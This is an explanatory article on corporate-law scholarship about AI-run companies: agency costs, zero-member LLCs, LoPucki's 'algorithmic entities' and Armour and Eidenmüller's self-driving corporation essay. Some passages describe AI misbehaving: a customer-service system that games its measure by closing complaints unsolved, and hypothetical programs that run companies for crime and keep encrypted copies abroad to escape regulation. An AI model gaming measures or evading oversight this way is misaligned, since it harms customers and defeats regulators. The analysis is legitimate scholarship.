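# The self-driving corporation argument in corporate law

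## Why corporate law is built around the conflict between managers and shareholders

The self-driving corporation argument concerns what corporate law should do once artificial intelligence (AI) runs companies. In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, an essay first posted in 2019, the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) argued that as software takes over management, the conflict between managers and shareholders will matter less, and that lawmakers should turn to the harm companies do to people outside them. Most scholars explain the core of corporate law as a response to that conflict. If they are right, the argument raises the question of what would be left of corporate law when AI manages companies.

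### Owners who do not control

The owner of a corner shop usually runs it, but a large company may have thousands of shareholders, who leave the running of it to a board of directors and the managers it appoints. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that such directors, looking after other people's money, would never watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with this passage.

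In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means measured how far control of large companies had become separated from ownership. He considered a company to be controlled by whoever had the actual power to choose most of its board. He then classified the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who controlled them. At the end of 1929, these companies held nearly half of the country's non-financial corporate wealth. Managers ultimately controlled 44 per cent of the companies and 58 per cent of their combined wealth. People who owned at least half of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies. Means admitted that some of his classifications were careful guesses, because he had reasonably reliable information on only just under two-thirds of the companies.

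His extreme case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. Its largest shareholder held about a third of one per cent of the stock, and its twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. A shareholder with so small a stake can skip the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that hardly counts, or sign a proxy, which hands the vote to a committee the managers have picked. That committee elects the next board. Managers who own almost no stock can therefore choose their own successors, and Means thought their position fairly secure unless they ran the company badly enough to provoke a revolt.

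These studies supplied the figures for *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which Means wrote with the lawyer Adolf Berle. According to Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, Means produced the book's statistics on two trends, the separation of ownership from control and the growing concentration of industry in a few huge firms. Lawyers focused on the separation. Tsuk (2005) found it surprising that corporate law scholars do not remember the book as a warning about corporate power, which it also was. Their focus on separation leads scholars to ask whether companies serve their shareholders rather than what companies do to everyone else.

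### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling gave the worry about managers a form that economists could work with. In their terms a principal is a person who engages someone else, the agent, to perform a service that involves taking some decisions on the principal's behalf. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes decide differently from how the principal would wish. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as plain observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, that is, on guarantees of good conduct or of compensation for bad conduct. Neither kind of spending removes the problem altogether. The value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best is the residual loss, and the three together make up agency costs:

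agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

A firm might be worth 100 under a perfectly faithful manager. Its owners spend 3 on auditors and reports, and the manager spends 1 on guarantees. The manager still chooses a few comfortable projects over better ones, which costs the owners another 6. Agency costs are 3 + 1 + 6 = 10, so the firm is worth 90.

Jensen and Meckling defined residual loss as what remains after the parties have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worth doing, so the 6 is not waste that stricter owners would have eliminated. If spending a further 2 on auditors would recover only 1 of the 6, the owners are better off accepting the loss. Jensen and Meckling could therefore hold that a manager's failure to maximise the firm's value is consistent with efficiency, because the owners could not have hired a perfectly faithful manager who would make the firm worth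 100.

Managers also bear part of the cost. Investors pay less for shares when they expect a manager to serve himself, and shareholders will pay a manager more if they can trust him. Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman (2009) concluded from this, in *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, that legal limits on agents often benefit the agents at least as much as the principals. For instance, a ban on insider trading should raise the pay shareholders are willing to offer managers.

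### The standard account and its tools

Two books set out the account of corporate law that grew from these ideas: *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, and *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, a comparative work by Reinier Kraakman and co-authors, including Armour. In his essay with Eidenmüller, Armour therefore questions an account that he helped to write.

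In the opening chapter of the *Anatomy*'s third edition, Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, give corporate law two jobs. It supplies businesses with a standard legal form, and it holds down the costs of conflict among the people who take part in them. They describe three such conflicts:

- **Managers and shareholders.** The managers are the agents, and may run the company for their own benefit.
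- **Controlling and minority shareholders.** A majority owner might sell the company his own land at an inflated price. This conflict is more prominent in countries such as Brazil and Italy, where even listed companies have traditionally had a controlling shareholder, than in the United States or Britain.
- **The firm and those who contract with it.** Here the firm itself is the agent. It might borrow on the strength of a safe business and then gamble with the money, or mislead its customers.

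A manager completely loyal to the shareholders would end only the first of these conflicts. Such a manager could even make the third worse, because shareholders sometimes gain at a lender's expense.

The third conflict also leaves out people who have no contract with the company, such as a family living downwind of its factory. It covers only parties with contracts, such as banks, workers and customers, who can hold out for better terms.

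Lawmakers address these conflicts with a fairly small set of tools, and the central one is the board. Officers propose and carry out business decisions, while the board hires and monitors the officers and approves their decisions. A board normally has several members, who can check one another. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on the largest transactions, such as mergers. Directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, and a court may later decide whether a deal between a director and the company was fair. Disclosure rules require a company to publish information about itself before it sells shares to the public. Incentive pay ties a manager's reward to the shareholders' gains.

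When managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy a large block of shares cheaply, vote the managers out and profit from the recovery. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, argued that the mere threat of such a takeover gives managers a reason to keep the share price high.

The tools have different weaknesses. Votes are of little use to thousands of scattered shareholders who cannot coordinate, as at the Pennsylvania Railroad. Armour and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that duties and disclosure rules need a competent court or regulator that can establish what the manager did. Most of the tools also depend on the manager being a person who wants to be paid, wants to keep the job and fears being taken to court.

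### Harm to strangers

None of these tools protects the family downwind, and the standard account doesn't require them to. Armour and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the aim of corporate law is the welfare of everyone a company affects, including local communities. They then set out the case for pursuing that aim by serving shareholders. Shareholders receive what is left after the company has paid everyone with a contractual claim on it. Lenders, workers and customers will generally deal with the company only if they expect to benefit. To increase what is left for shareholders, the company must therefore offer these groups terms they will accept, so managers who pursue shareholder value tend to benefit everyone who deals with the firm.

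That reasoning rests on consent, which the neighbours never gave, so the account relies on other law to protect them. Suppose a cheaper process adds 15 to a factory's profit but does 20 worth of damage to the people nearby. The 20 is an externality, a cost that a firm imposes on outsiders and does not pay. A manager who looks only at profit will adopt the process. If tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, makes the company pay the 20, the same manager will drop it, even without caring about the neighbours. Environmental law can reach the same result with a prohibition or a fine. Pollution does the same damage to a river whether a corporation or a sole trader causes it, so there seems to be no reason to put such rules into corporate law. For Armour and Eidenmüller, the corollary of the standard account is that regulatory norms should apply equally to all actors, corporate or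 not.

The division of labour works only if the company actually has to pay for the harm it causes and whoever makes its decisions responds to the prospect of paying.

Not everyone accepts this division. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, called it the canonical view among economically minded lawyers and argued that it is wrong both as a description of the law and as an ideal. He argued that managers already have considerable legal discretion to give up profits for the public good. Armour and colleagues (2017), who set out the standard account, also have reservations about it. A company bent on profit has a reason to lobby against rules that make it pay for harm, and they accepted that where lobbying weakens those rules, it may be right to change how companies govern themselves. They treated the link between shareholder value and social welfare as an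 empirical question on which reasonable people differ. They also noted that lawmakers have always used corporate law for wider social ends, and did so with new enthusiasm after the financial crisis. The idea that corporate law should protect outsiders is therefore an old one, though the standard account gives it only a minor role.

Limited liability is where corporate law itself affects whether a company pays. Under this rule, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. In Easterbrook and Fischel's example, a person who pays $100 for stock risks only $100. The benefits are large. Investors can spread their money over many companies without watching each one closely or checking how rich their fellow shareholders are. Because a buyer's personal wealth is not at stake, all shares of a class can trade at a single price, which makes takeovers easier.

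Limited liability shifts some of the shareholders' risk to the company's creditors. A bank charges interest to match that risk, but an accident victim becomes a creditor without agreeing to it and has no chance to charge for it. If a company with assets of 10 does harm worth 30 and has no insurance, it pays at most 10. The victims bear the remaining loss of at least 20 because they can't collect from the shareholders' personal wealth. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

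Scholars have long disputed how serious this gap is. Easterbrook and Fischel conceded that injured strangers bear risk for which nobody compensates them, but thought that companies' own reasons to insure limit that risk. They also granted that full insurance is not worthwhile for companies. Armour and colleagues were more doubtful about limited liability in 2017, writing that the compelling reasons for applying it to lenders generally do not extend to people the company has negligently injured, and that applying it to them may not even be socially valuable. The law also lets a company widen the gap deliberately by placing a dangerous line of business in a separate subsidiary with few assets. The parent company, as a shareholder, can then lose only what it put in.

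### Agents, goals and misalignment

Economists, lawyers and computer scientists use the word "agent" differently. Economists use it most broadly. For Armour and colleagues, writing in 2009, an agency problem arises whenever one party's welfare depends on what another does, so a majority shareholder is the agent of the minority. Lawyers would not call the majority shareholder an agent on that basis, because in law an agent is someone with authority to act for another person and to bind that person, as when an officer signs a contract for the company. In computer science, an AI agent is software that plans and acts towards a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Software that orders a factory's steel and negotiates the price is an AI agent. It also creates an agency problem in the economists' sense, because the factory owners' profits depend on its choices, but this does not by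 itself make the software anyone's agent in law.

People who hand a decision to software have to specify what they want from it. The goal function is the formal statement of what an automated system is meant to maximise. Misalignment is a lasting difference between what an AI system pursues and what those responsible for it intended. Suppose a telephone company wants contented customers and sets its customer-service software to close as many complaints as possible. If the software learns to close complaints without solving them, it is misaligned, whereas a single wrong answer to one caller would only be an error. Here the company chose a bad goal function, but misalignment can also occur with a good one. Armour and Eidenmüller explain that in machine learning, programmers do not write the solution in advance; the system derives it from data. What it learns to pursue may then differ from what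 the goal function states. Jensen and Meckling had self-interested people in mind when they defined residual loss, but their definition compares the agent's decisions with those that would have served the principal best, whatever the agent's motive. The customers the telephone company loses therefore count as residual loss, even though the software gains nothing from closing complaints.

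## Companies without human managers in legal scholarship, 2014 to 2019

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that invested in treatments for age-related disease, announced that it had appointed an algorithm to its board. The algorithm, Vital, searched data on life science companies for patterns that might predict which would succeed. The fund's announcement, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), promised the software "an equal vote on investment decisions". The press took this literally, and Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* counted Vital as the sixth board member.

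Vital did not become a director under Hong Kong law, as the German law professor Florian Möslein pointed out in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018). In a 2017 interview, which the technology company Appier reposted as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said the board treated Vital as a member "with observer status" and had agreed to make no investment that Vital did not support. Vital therefore had a veto over investments, although it held no legal office and the board could drop the rule. No human director had such a veto, because the other directors could outvote any one of them.

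Later accounts still give Vital a vote, among them the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*. A real claim to one came only in October 2025, when Kazakhstan's national wealth fund announced a system called SKAI as a voting member of its board, as Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

Vital advised a board of human directors. A month before its appointment, the American law professor Shawn Bayern had published a way for a company to operate without human managers.

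### The company with no members

Bayern's argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) starts with Bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank or company manages. Bitcoin lets a program hold and send funds without an account in anyone's name. Software that runs a network of vending machines could keep the revenue and pay people to restock the machines. But the law treats software as property, so the program would need to act through a legal person to sign a lease or sue a supplier.

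Bayern proposed the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form with few fixed rules about internal organisation. The law calls its owners members. They decide how to run it in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody now disputes that one member is enough, although lawyers once thought of the one-person company as a loophole.
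2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides. Courts must be willing to enforce an agreement that leaves so much open. Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts which defer to algorithms may be too indefinite, and Bayern replies that courts already enforce far vaguer ones.
3. The founder transfers the computers, and any rights in the software, to the LLC. The statutes allow an LLC to own both.
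4. The founder withdraws. The company survives only if the statute lets an LLC exist without members.

The LLC can then own property, make contracts and go to court, and its program need not be very intelligent. Regulators can still act against the LLC, and people can sue it. The program would have to be able to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose those cases by default.

Most of the dispute concerns the last step, when the LLC's only member leaves. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argued that courts would not let the LLC continue for long after that. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", which Scherer reads to mean that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute provides for LLCs that have lost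 all their members. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) note in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that this section mentions a period of 180 days but lets the operating agreement set a different one.

Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger than his opponents', but he is less convincing about the purpose of the statute. A time limit suggests that legislators wanted to give a company time to find a new member, while his argument requires courts to read it as permission never to find one. Lynn LoPucki also found this reading questionable in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), but agreed with Bayern that software can lawfully run a company.

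The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the founder can satisfy a rule that requires members. In Bayern's alternative, the founder forms two LLCs controlled by the same program, makes each the sole member of the other, and withdraws from both. Delaware's corporation statute bars a subsidiary from voting shares in its parent, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule. LoPucki accepted that the paired companies would work.

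A founder could also keep human members and leave them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, most of them strangers to one another, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them to promise to always vote no. At most 980 can then agree, so the members cannot take away the program's authority. A member could ask a court to dissolve the deadlocked company, but American courts do so sparingly.

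Bayern and colleagues describe a wealthy founder who wants to preserve an archive forever and does not trust future human managers to keep to the task. Software appeals to this founder as a way to eliminate agency costs. The plan depends on what one can call the fidelity assumption, that an automated decision-maker carries out the goal set for it and has no other. If the assumption is wrong, the founder's withdrawal makes matters worse, because it removes the only person with the legal power to rewrite the operating agreement and, in Jensen and Meckling's terms, leaves no principal to monitor the agent.

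### Where the law requires a human

Corporations are harder for software to take over than LLCs because they have directors. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. But Section 141(a) puts a corporation under a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's charter.

LoPucki tested the exception by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter provides that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter, and in 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing. A filing office's acceptance settles less than a court ruling would, but it means that such a corporation can exist and do business before any judge has considered it.

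LoPucki also surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States, while Bayern and colleagues examined German, Swiss and British law in more detail. The table combines their findings on the law as it stood in 2017 and 2018.

| Legal form | Humans required | Opening for software |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Every director, if there is a board | The charter can abolish the board |
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Two LLCs can own each other |
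| UK company | At least one director | Two corporate directors can outvote the human |
| UK limited liability partnership | None | Both partners can be companies |
| German GmbH (private limited company) | Every director | The owner can dismiss a director at any time |
| Swiss stock corporation | Every director, and at least one | The owner can cover the liability of a director who leaves decisions to software |
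| Swiss foundation | Trustees, at least three | It has no members, but the state supervises it |

German scholars had debated companies without members since 1915. A GmbH can lose its last member by acquiring all of its own shares. On the prevailing view, it may then exist only for a transitional period before it is dissolved. One argument against letting it continue was that it had nobody to make its decisions, but Bayern and colleagues observed that an autonomous system could make them. The rule that directors must be natural persons is a firmer obstacle. Some lawyers have challenged it as unconstitutional, but in 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar provision.

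British law was moving towards more human control. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors, subject to possible exceptions, but the ban was still not in force two years later. Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024) listed the UK, the United States and Australia among the countries that allow only natural persons on boards. That is stricter than the British rule Bayern and colleagues found in 2017, when a company could still be a director alongside a human. The description is accurate for American boards, but it doesn't cover LoPucki's corporation, which has no board.

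A rule that requires a human director does not ensure that a human makes the decisions. LoPucki described a trade in nominee directors, people who sell their names to companies and act on the owner's written instructions. Journalists had found two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships. Directors everywhere owe their duties to the company, whoever appointed them, but they usually do what an owner who can dismiss them at will wants. If that owner is a company controlled by a program, the program can direct the nominee. The rule then gives the authorities a person to hold responsible who may know very little about the business.

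### Why LoPucki expected crime

Bayern saw few dangers in letting a program control an LLC. He argued that a program can already do nearly everything an LLC would allow if a single human or company is willing to act for it. LoPucki replied that this collaborator is a safeguard, because almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, out of sympathy for the victims or fear of prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure too. An "algorithmic entity", LoPucki's term for a legal entity that a program controls without human participation, lacks this safeguard.

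He therefore expected these entities to do best in crime, where having no one to arrest gives them their greatest advantage over companies that people control. A founder who tells a program to maximise financial returns and then gives up control may also escape conviction for the crimes it later commits, because prosecutors must prove intent.

A legal entity gives a program access to the ordinary economy, which crime alone does not. In LoPucki's example, a program encrypts people's files and collects a ransom in bitcoin. Without an identity, the program cannot use the money to rent a building or open a bank account, and using a false human identity is a fraud that someone may discover. A company provides a lawful identity for a small fee.

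Programs are also easy to copy. LoPucki supposes that ten jurisdictions are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in each would have, on average, one surviving copy. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an entity in a single jurisdiction.

LoPucki's claim about deterrence is narrower than his talk of ruthlessness suggests. He held that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, but he distinguished those goals from the means it uses. A program that pursues profit has a reason to drop a fraud if the expected fine exceeds the gain, provided its company has assets to lose. Threats don't deter a program whose goal is the harm itself, or one that acts through a judgment-proof company. LoPucki, too, made the fidelity assumption. He considered these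 entities dangerous because they pursue the founder's goal without scruple, and he gave little attention to a program that departs from that goal.

### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked his construction. LoPucki thought this naive, because a state that banned algorithmic entities would lose business and founders would form them elsewhere. A business can form a company in one state and operate in almost any other, and the first state's law continues to govern the company's internal affairs. States and countries earn fees from companies that form under their law, and in 2005 this business brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. Existing entities could also leave a state that banned them, and six of the eight foreign jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey offered at least one way for companies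 to move in and out. In Delaware, a draft bill of June 2026 would create an AI-managed entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

Enforcement also requires officials to know which companies have no human in control. LoPucki cited an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity document.

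Bayern moved closer to his critic's view on this point. He still maintained in 2019 that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relied on. But in a post for the Oxford law faculty's blog that November, Bayern (2019) wrote that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous entities, since one permissive jurisdiction is enough to allow them. The two still disagreed about whether they should be prevented.

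LoPucki's pessimism depends on his stated assumption that governments will fail to regulate the algorithms directly. A safety rule for software would apply to a program whether or not it controlled a company, and wherever that company was formed. LoPucki accepted that such regulation might succeed, although he thought a program could evade it by keeping encrypted copies of itself abroad. Governments can also seize whatever a company owns on their territory. Charter competition therefore weakens company law as a means of control, but leaves governments with other means.

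LoPucki also overstated the agreement among legal scholars. In a newspaper article, also called *Algorithmic entities* (2018), he reported a consensus that anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation, although Scherer had already published objections to the LLC version and LoPucki had cited them.

### Software as a director

Möslein was more interested in ordinary companies, which have shareholders and a board. He asked how far human directors may rely on AI, whether the law might one day require them to use it, and whether AI may take their place. Martin Petrin soon went further and predicted that software would replace human directors and managers.

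Möslein started from the account in *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* and examined whether the tools it describes for controlling directors would work on software. He expected difficulties. For example, directors everywhere must act honestly and in good faith, a duty that presupposes humanlike beliefs and motives. A court can ask whether a director believed that a deal would benefit the company, but it is unclear what that question would mean for Vital. Möslein concluded that corporate law would need to adapt its rules to such directors. He did not ask whether controlling directors on the shareholders' behalf should remain the law's main task once the directors were machines.

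## Armour and Eidenmüller's argument of 2019, step by step

In August 2019, Armour and Eidenmüller posted their essay as a working paper, taking up the question that Möslein had left open. They complained that much legal writing on AI assumed a great deal about its abilities without a well-informed account of its limits. They therefore began with what the technology could do, used the economics of business organisation to work out how firms would apply it, and only then asked what this would mean for the law.

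Armour and Eidenmüller went through this exercise twice, once for the AI of 2019, which helped people make decisions, and once for a future AI that would replace them. They concluded that directors' duties grow while AI only assists them but disappear once it replaces them on the board.

### The premises and the conclusion

The reasoning has ten steps. The page numbers are those of the version that the *Harvard Business Law Review* published in 2020.

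While AI assists the people who decide:

1. AI can support managers' decisions, but it cannot yet replace the people at the top (pages 90 and 96–99).
2. With its support, fewer people can achieve the same results (pages 90 and 103).
3. Automated decisions "do not lack fidelity", so they should carry lower agency costs than human ones (page 90).
4. People still choose, train and test the automated systems, and these choices can affect the whole company (pages 90 and 103).
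5. Total agency costs therefore "may not decrease", and directors have more to oversee (pages 103–105).

Once AI can replace the board:

6. Where algorithms manage better than people, competition will force companies to do without human decision-makers (page 108).
7. Human managers pursue interests of their own, whereas algorithms "simply optimize a given goal function" (page 108).
8. The choice of that goal takes the place of agency problems as the central question of corporate governance (pages 108–109).
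9. A company without directors has nobody whom a court could hold liable for poor oversight (pages 91 and 107).
10. The company can still injure outsiders, and may have too little money to compensate them (pages 107 and 111–112).

Armour and Eidenmüller conclude that company law will change from a mainly private body of rules, which helps businesses lower their costs, into a more public one, which regulates them (pages 91 and 114–115). They also recommend that if the law stops requiring human directors, it "must deploy other regulatory devices" to protect investors and outsiders (page 92). The recommendation could be right even if the forecast is wrong, since legislators may fail to do what they should. Armour and Eidenmüller expected some states to attract self-driving corporations with lax rules.

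### Why fewer managers may not mean lower agency costs

Most business AI in 2019 used supervised learning, which starts from examples that people have labelled. A bank, for example, might label its old loans as repaid or unpaid. The system then finds the features that best predict repayment and uses them to assess new applicants. Armour and Eidenmüller cited an estimate that about 95 per cent of machine-learning applications worked this way.

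The method needs many similar cases, so it suits questions that come up often and in much the same form everywhere. Most strategic decisions, such as whether to merge with a particular rival, are rare and peculiar to one firm. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore thought the AI of the time would not replace top managers.

For a system of this kind, the claim about fidelity is easy to accept. A loan officer may favour a friend or avoid a tedious file, while the bank's software has no such personal motives. Faithful software can still be inaccurate, however. If the bank trained it on loans from a boom, it may lend too freely in a recession, and the resulting losses are residual loss even though nobody was disloyal. Automation lowers agency costs only if the software's errors cost less than the errors and self-interest of the people it replaces.

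Somebody also has to choose the software, decide which data to train it on and test the result. These people are agents too, and their decisions affect more of the business than those of the staff the software replaces. An executive who approves a flawed lending system can spoil every loan it handles, whereas a loan officer who favours friends spoils only a few. Armour and Eidenmüller call the agency costs of such executive decisions "strategic" because they can affect the performance of the whole company. In a footnote, they imagine managers who use AI to entrench themselves in their jobs, or who run a surveillance algorithm in clear breach of privacy rules.

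Suppose a firm's agency costs are 10, all from everyday decisions, and automation cuts these to 4. An executive then picks a badly tested system, perhaps because the supplier is an old colleague, and this costs the firm 5. The board spends another 1 on experts to check such choices. Agency costs are now 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, the same as before. Armour and Eidenmüller claim only that agency costs may "just change shape" (page 103), not that this will be the usual result.

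### Data governance

Armour and Eidenmüller call the management of these risks data governance. It begins with what data a company may collect, which privacy, copyright and confidentiality rules limit. Customers or employees may also resent collection that the law allows. The data must also resemble the cases the system will face. Many developers trained software on the emails of Enron, the bankrupt American energy company, because a regulator had published them. By 2019 these emails were almost two decades old and reflected the American business idiom of their time, so they were of little help to many other users.

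Managers then have to decide how to measure success. An insurer might use a program to look for fraud among 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The program flags 50 claims, and 45 of them are fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 45/50, or 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of all fraudulent claims that it catches, is 45/100, or 45 per cent. An executive who reports only the precision to the board can make a program that misses more than half of the fraud look excellent. Which figure matters more depends on the program's purpose, and directors need to understand the difference to ask about it.

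Machine learning needs a measurable outcome, and a good score on even the right measure may not serve the company. Managers already pay too much attention to figures such as the share price, turnover and short-term risk. Armour and Eidenmüller call this "dashboard myopia" and fear that AI will make it worse. Harm to outsiders, ethical questions and long-term risks are hard to measure and easy to ignore. Armour and Eidenmüller consider this a problem even where the law tells companies to serve only shareholders, and a greater one where companies must balance several goals. A system that faithfully pursues a poor measure will sacrifice whatever the measure omits.

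Companies also have to reorganise to use AI well. They need to find tasks that suit it, change how they record data, and train employees to work with it. Employees must also want to use it, which may mean changing how the company pays and promotes them.

Boards need to supervise all of this, and Armour and Eidenmüller doubted that American boards were ready to do so. On a typical board, nearly everyone except the chief executive is an independent director, and independent directors often lack technical knowledge. In 2013, only 3 per cent of American public companies had a technology committee on their board. Armour and Eidenmüller saw a case for a separate data governance committee of independent directors with technical expertise. They reasoned that outsiders with general skills would be well placed to oversee machine learning, because firms mostly use it to answer questions that many of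 them share.

Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, directors must ensure that a system exists for reporting problems to them, but they are liable only if they fail in bad faith. Armour and Eidenmüller thought courts should be less forgiving of directors when poor data governance harms people outside the company. They wanted corporate law to do more for these outsiders even while AI only assists managers.

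### Competition and the choice of a goal

The argument no longer includes human directors once AI becomes good enough to replace them. Armour and Eidenmüller expected market pressure, not legislation, to drive this change. If an algorithm manages better than people do, a firm that keeps its human managers earns less than rivals that use the algorithm. The law would have to allow companies without human directors, but it would not have to require them.

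Armour and Eidenmüller give this step only a few sentences, and it is less certain than they make it sound. Replacing thousands of loan officers saves thousands of salaries, but replacing a board saves only a few, so the gain would have to come from better decisions, which are harder to prove. They also point out that removing the humans may help a company avoid liability (page 91), which would be a reason to automate even a board that decides at least as well as the software.

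They then contrast human managers, who have interests of their own, with algorithms, which pursue the goals set for them "precisely and thoroughly" and act in neither good nor bad faith. Möslein had written that robots were "unlikely" to breach a fiduciary duty. Armour and Eidenmüller criticised this as too imprecise, italicising "unlikely". Their objection seems to be that an algorithm is incapable of disloyalty, which is the strongest form of the fidelity assumption.

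If the manager cannot be disloyal, the remaining question is which goal to give it. The management board of a German stock corporation must act in the "best interests of the company", a vague phrase that leaves the board some freedom. Armour and Eidenmüller expected that a company run by an algorithm would have to replace this phrase with a precise goal function. Someone would have to decide how much the share price counts, over what period, and what should happen when goals conflict.

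For example, closing a plant might raise profits by 10 million euros and eliminate 200 jobs. If the goal function values each job at 40,000 euros, the jobs count for 8 million and the algorithm closes the plant. At 60,000 euros each, they count for 12 million and the plant stays open. A human board can make the same decision without stating what a job is worth, but the person who writes the goal function has to choose a number. A company required only to maximise shareholder value avoids this choice, though it still has to choose a time horizon.

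Armour and Eidenmüller therefore predicted an "intensive and controversial policy discussion" about corporate goals. They doubted that legislators would, or should, give an algorithm the discretion human directors have. They asked, for instance, whether the public would want a self-driving corporation to operate a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its share price in the short run.

Part of the agency problem remains under goal-setting, because the people who set the goal have their own interests. A founder could choose a goal function that favours his own shares over those of other investors, or an executive could choose a time horizon that ends with her bonus. Armour and Eidenmüller's account of strategic agency costs applies to both. In their conclusion, they mention such costs at the top of the firm (page 114), but also write that "traditional agency problems" will become secondary (page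 115). These claims are consistent only if the few people who choose the goal are easier to control than a board and its managers.

### The self-driving subsidiary

The technology for a fully self-driving corporation did not exist in 2019. Armour and Eidenmüller expected the technology to come first to subsidiaries with one narrow function. An AI that is worse than people at many things can still run such a company if the work depends on what the AI does better.

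Armour and Eidenmüller give two examples of self-driving corporations. The first is securitisation, in which a lender typically sells a pool of loans to a company created to hold them, and that company pays investors from the borrowers' repayments. The company has few decisions to make, so software could perhaps make them all. Armour and Eidenmüller only name this example, but they develop the second, a self-driving taxi. Customers order the taxi through an app, and software decides where it goes, processes the orders and sends the bills. If the taxi is a company's only business, software runs the whole company.

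A parent company might set up a subsidiary for each taxi because this makes each taxi's finances easier to see. It also limits what the parent can lose. Suppose a group owns 100 taxis worth 30,000 each, and one causes an accident that does 500,000 of harm. A single company that owns the whole fleet has assets of 3 million and can pay in full. If each taxi belongs to a separate company without insurance, the victims can recover at most 30,000.

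The division also affects how much the group will spend on safety. A better sensor might cost 2,000 per taxi and reduce the chance of such an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents an expected 0.005 × 500,000 = 2,500 of harm, which is more than its price, so the company with the whole fleet would buy it. A company with one taxi can never pay more than 30,000, so the sensor saves it only 0.005 × 30,000 = 150. That company will not buy the sensor, even if the software running the company follows its goal perfectly.

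Armour and Eidenmüller acknowledge that this incentive also exists in subsidiaries run by people. But a human manager may be personally liable for taking such risks, which restrains him even when the company has little to lose. A self-driving subsidiary has no such manager. The parent's investors can still hold the parent's directors to account for deciding to automate the subsidiary, but an accident victim cannot, because there is "no longer a point of human contact" (page 91). Courts sometimes make shareholders who have abused the corporate form pay the company's debts, but an ordinary accident involves no such abuse. Armour and Eidenmüller would fill this gap mainly with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

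The example is the essay's best support for their conclusion, because it does not require the AI to be disloyal, mistaken or even very capable. However, it shows only part of that conclusion, that outsiders will need more protection, and leaves open whether shareholders will need less.

### What a rule requiring human directors would be for

Armour and Eidenmüller saw the rule that directors must be human as a "strong hint" of the coming change. If AI could manage a company at lower cost, this rule would no longer help investors to organise their business cheaply. Its main purpose would be to regulate the company by ensuring that a person is responsible for overseeing it. The rule's wording in Delaware's Section 141(b) could stay the same while its function changed.

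In a footnote, Armour and Eidenmüller say that the traditional case for the rule, which appeals to transparency and accountability, is weak. They also find it inconsistent with the many legal systems that let a company act as the general partner (the managing member) of a partnership.

As with LoPucki's nominee directors, the rule would achieve little unless the person understood the business and could overrule the program.

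The predicted change in the rule's function also depends on the fidelity assumption. If the AI might pursue a goal of its own, shareholders would want a human director to watch it, just as they now want directors to watch managers. The rule would then keep its old function of protecting investors while also protecting outsiders.

### Goal alignment and algorithmic failure

Armour and Eidenmüller recognise that AI can pursue the wrong goal. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on "goal alignment", which they describe as ensuring that an application's objective corresponds to desirable human values (page 101). They also warn that algorithms follow their goals rigidly, so one given a very one-sided goal will pursue it "with utmost effectiveness" (page 109).

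Both warnings concern a badly chosen goal. Misalignment can also occur with a well-chosen goal, if the system learns to pursue something else. Armour and Eidenmüller assume that the system will learn the intended goal when they write of "a given goal function".

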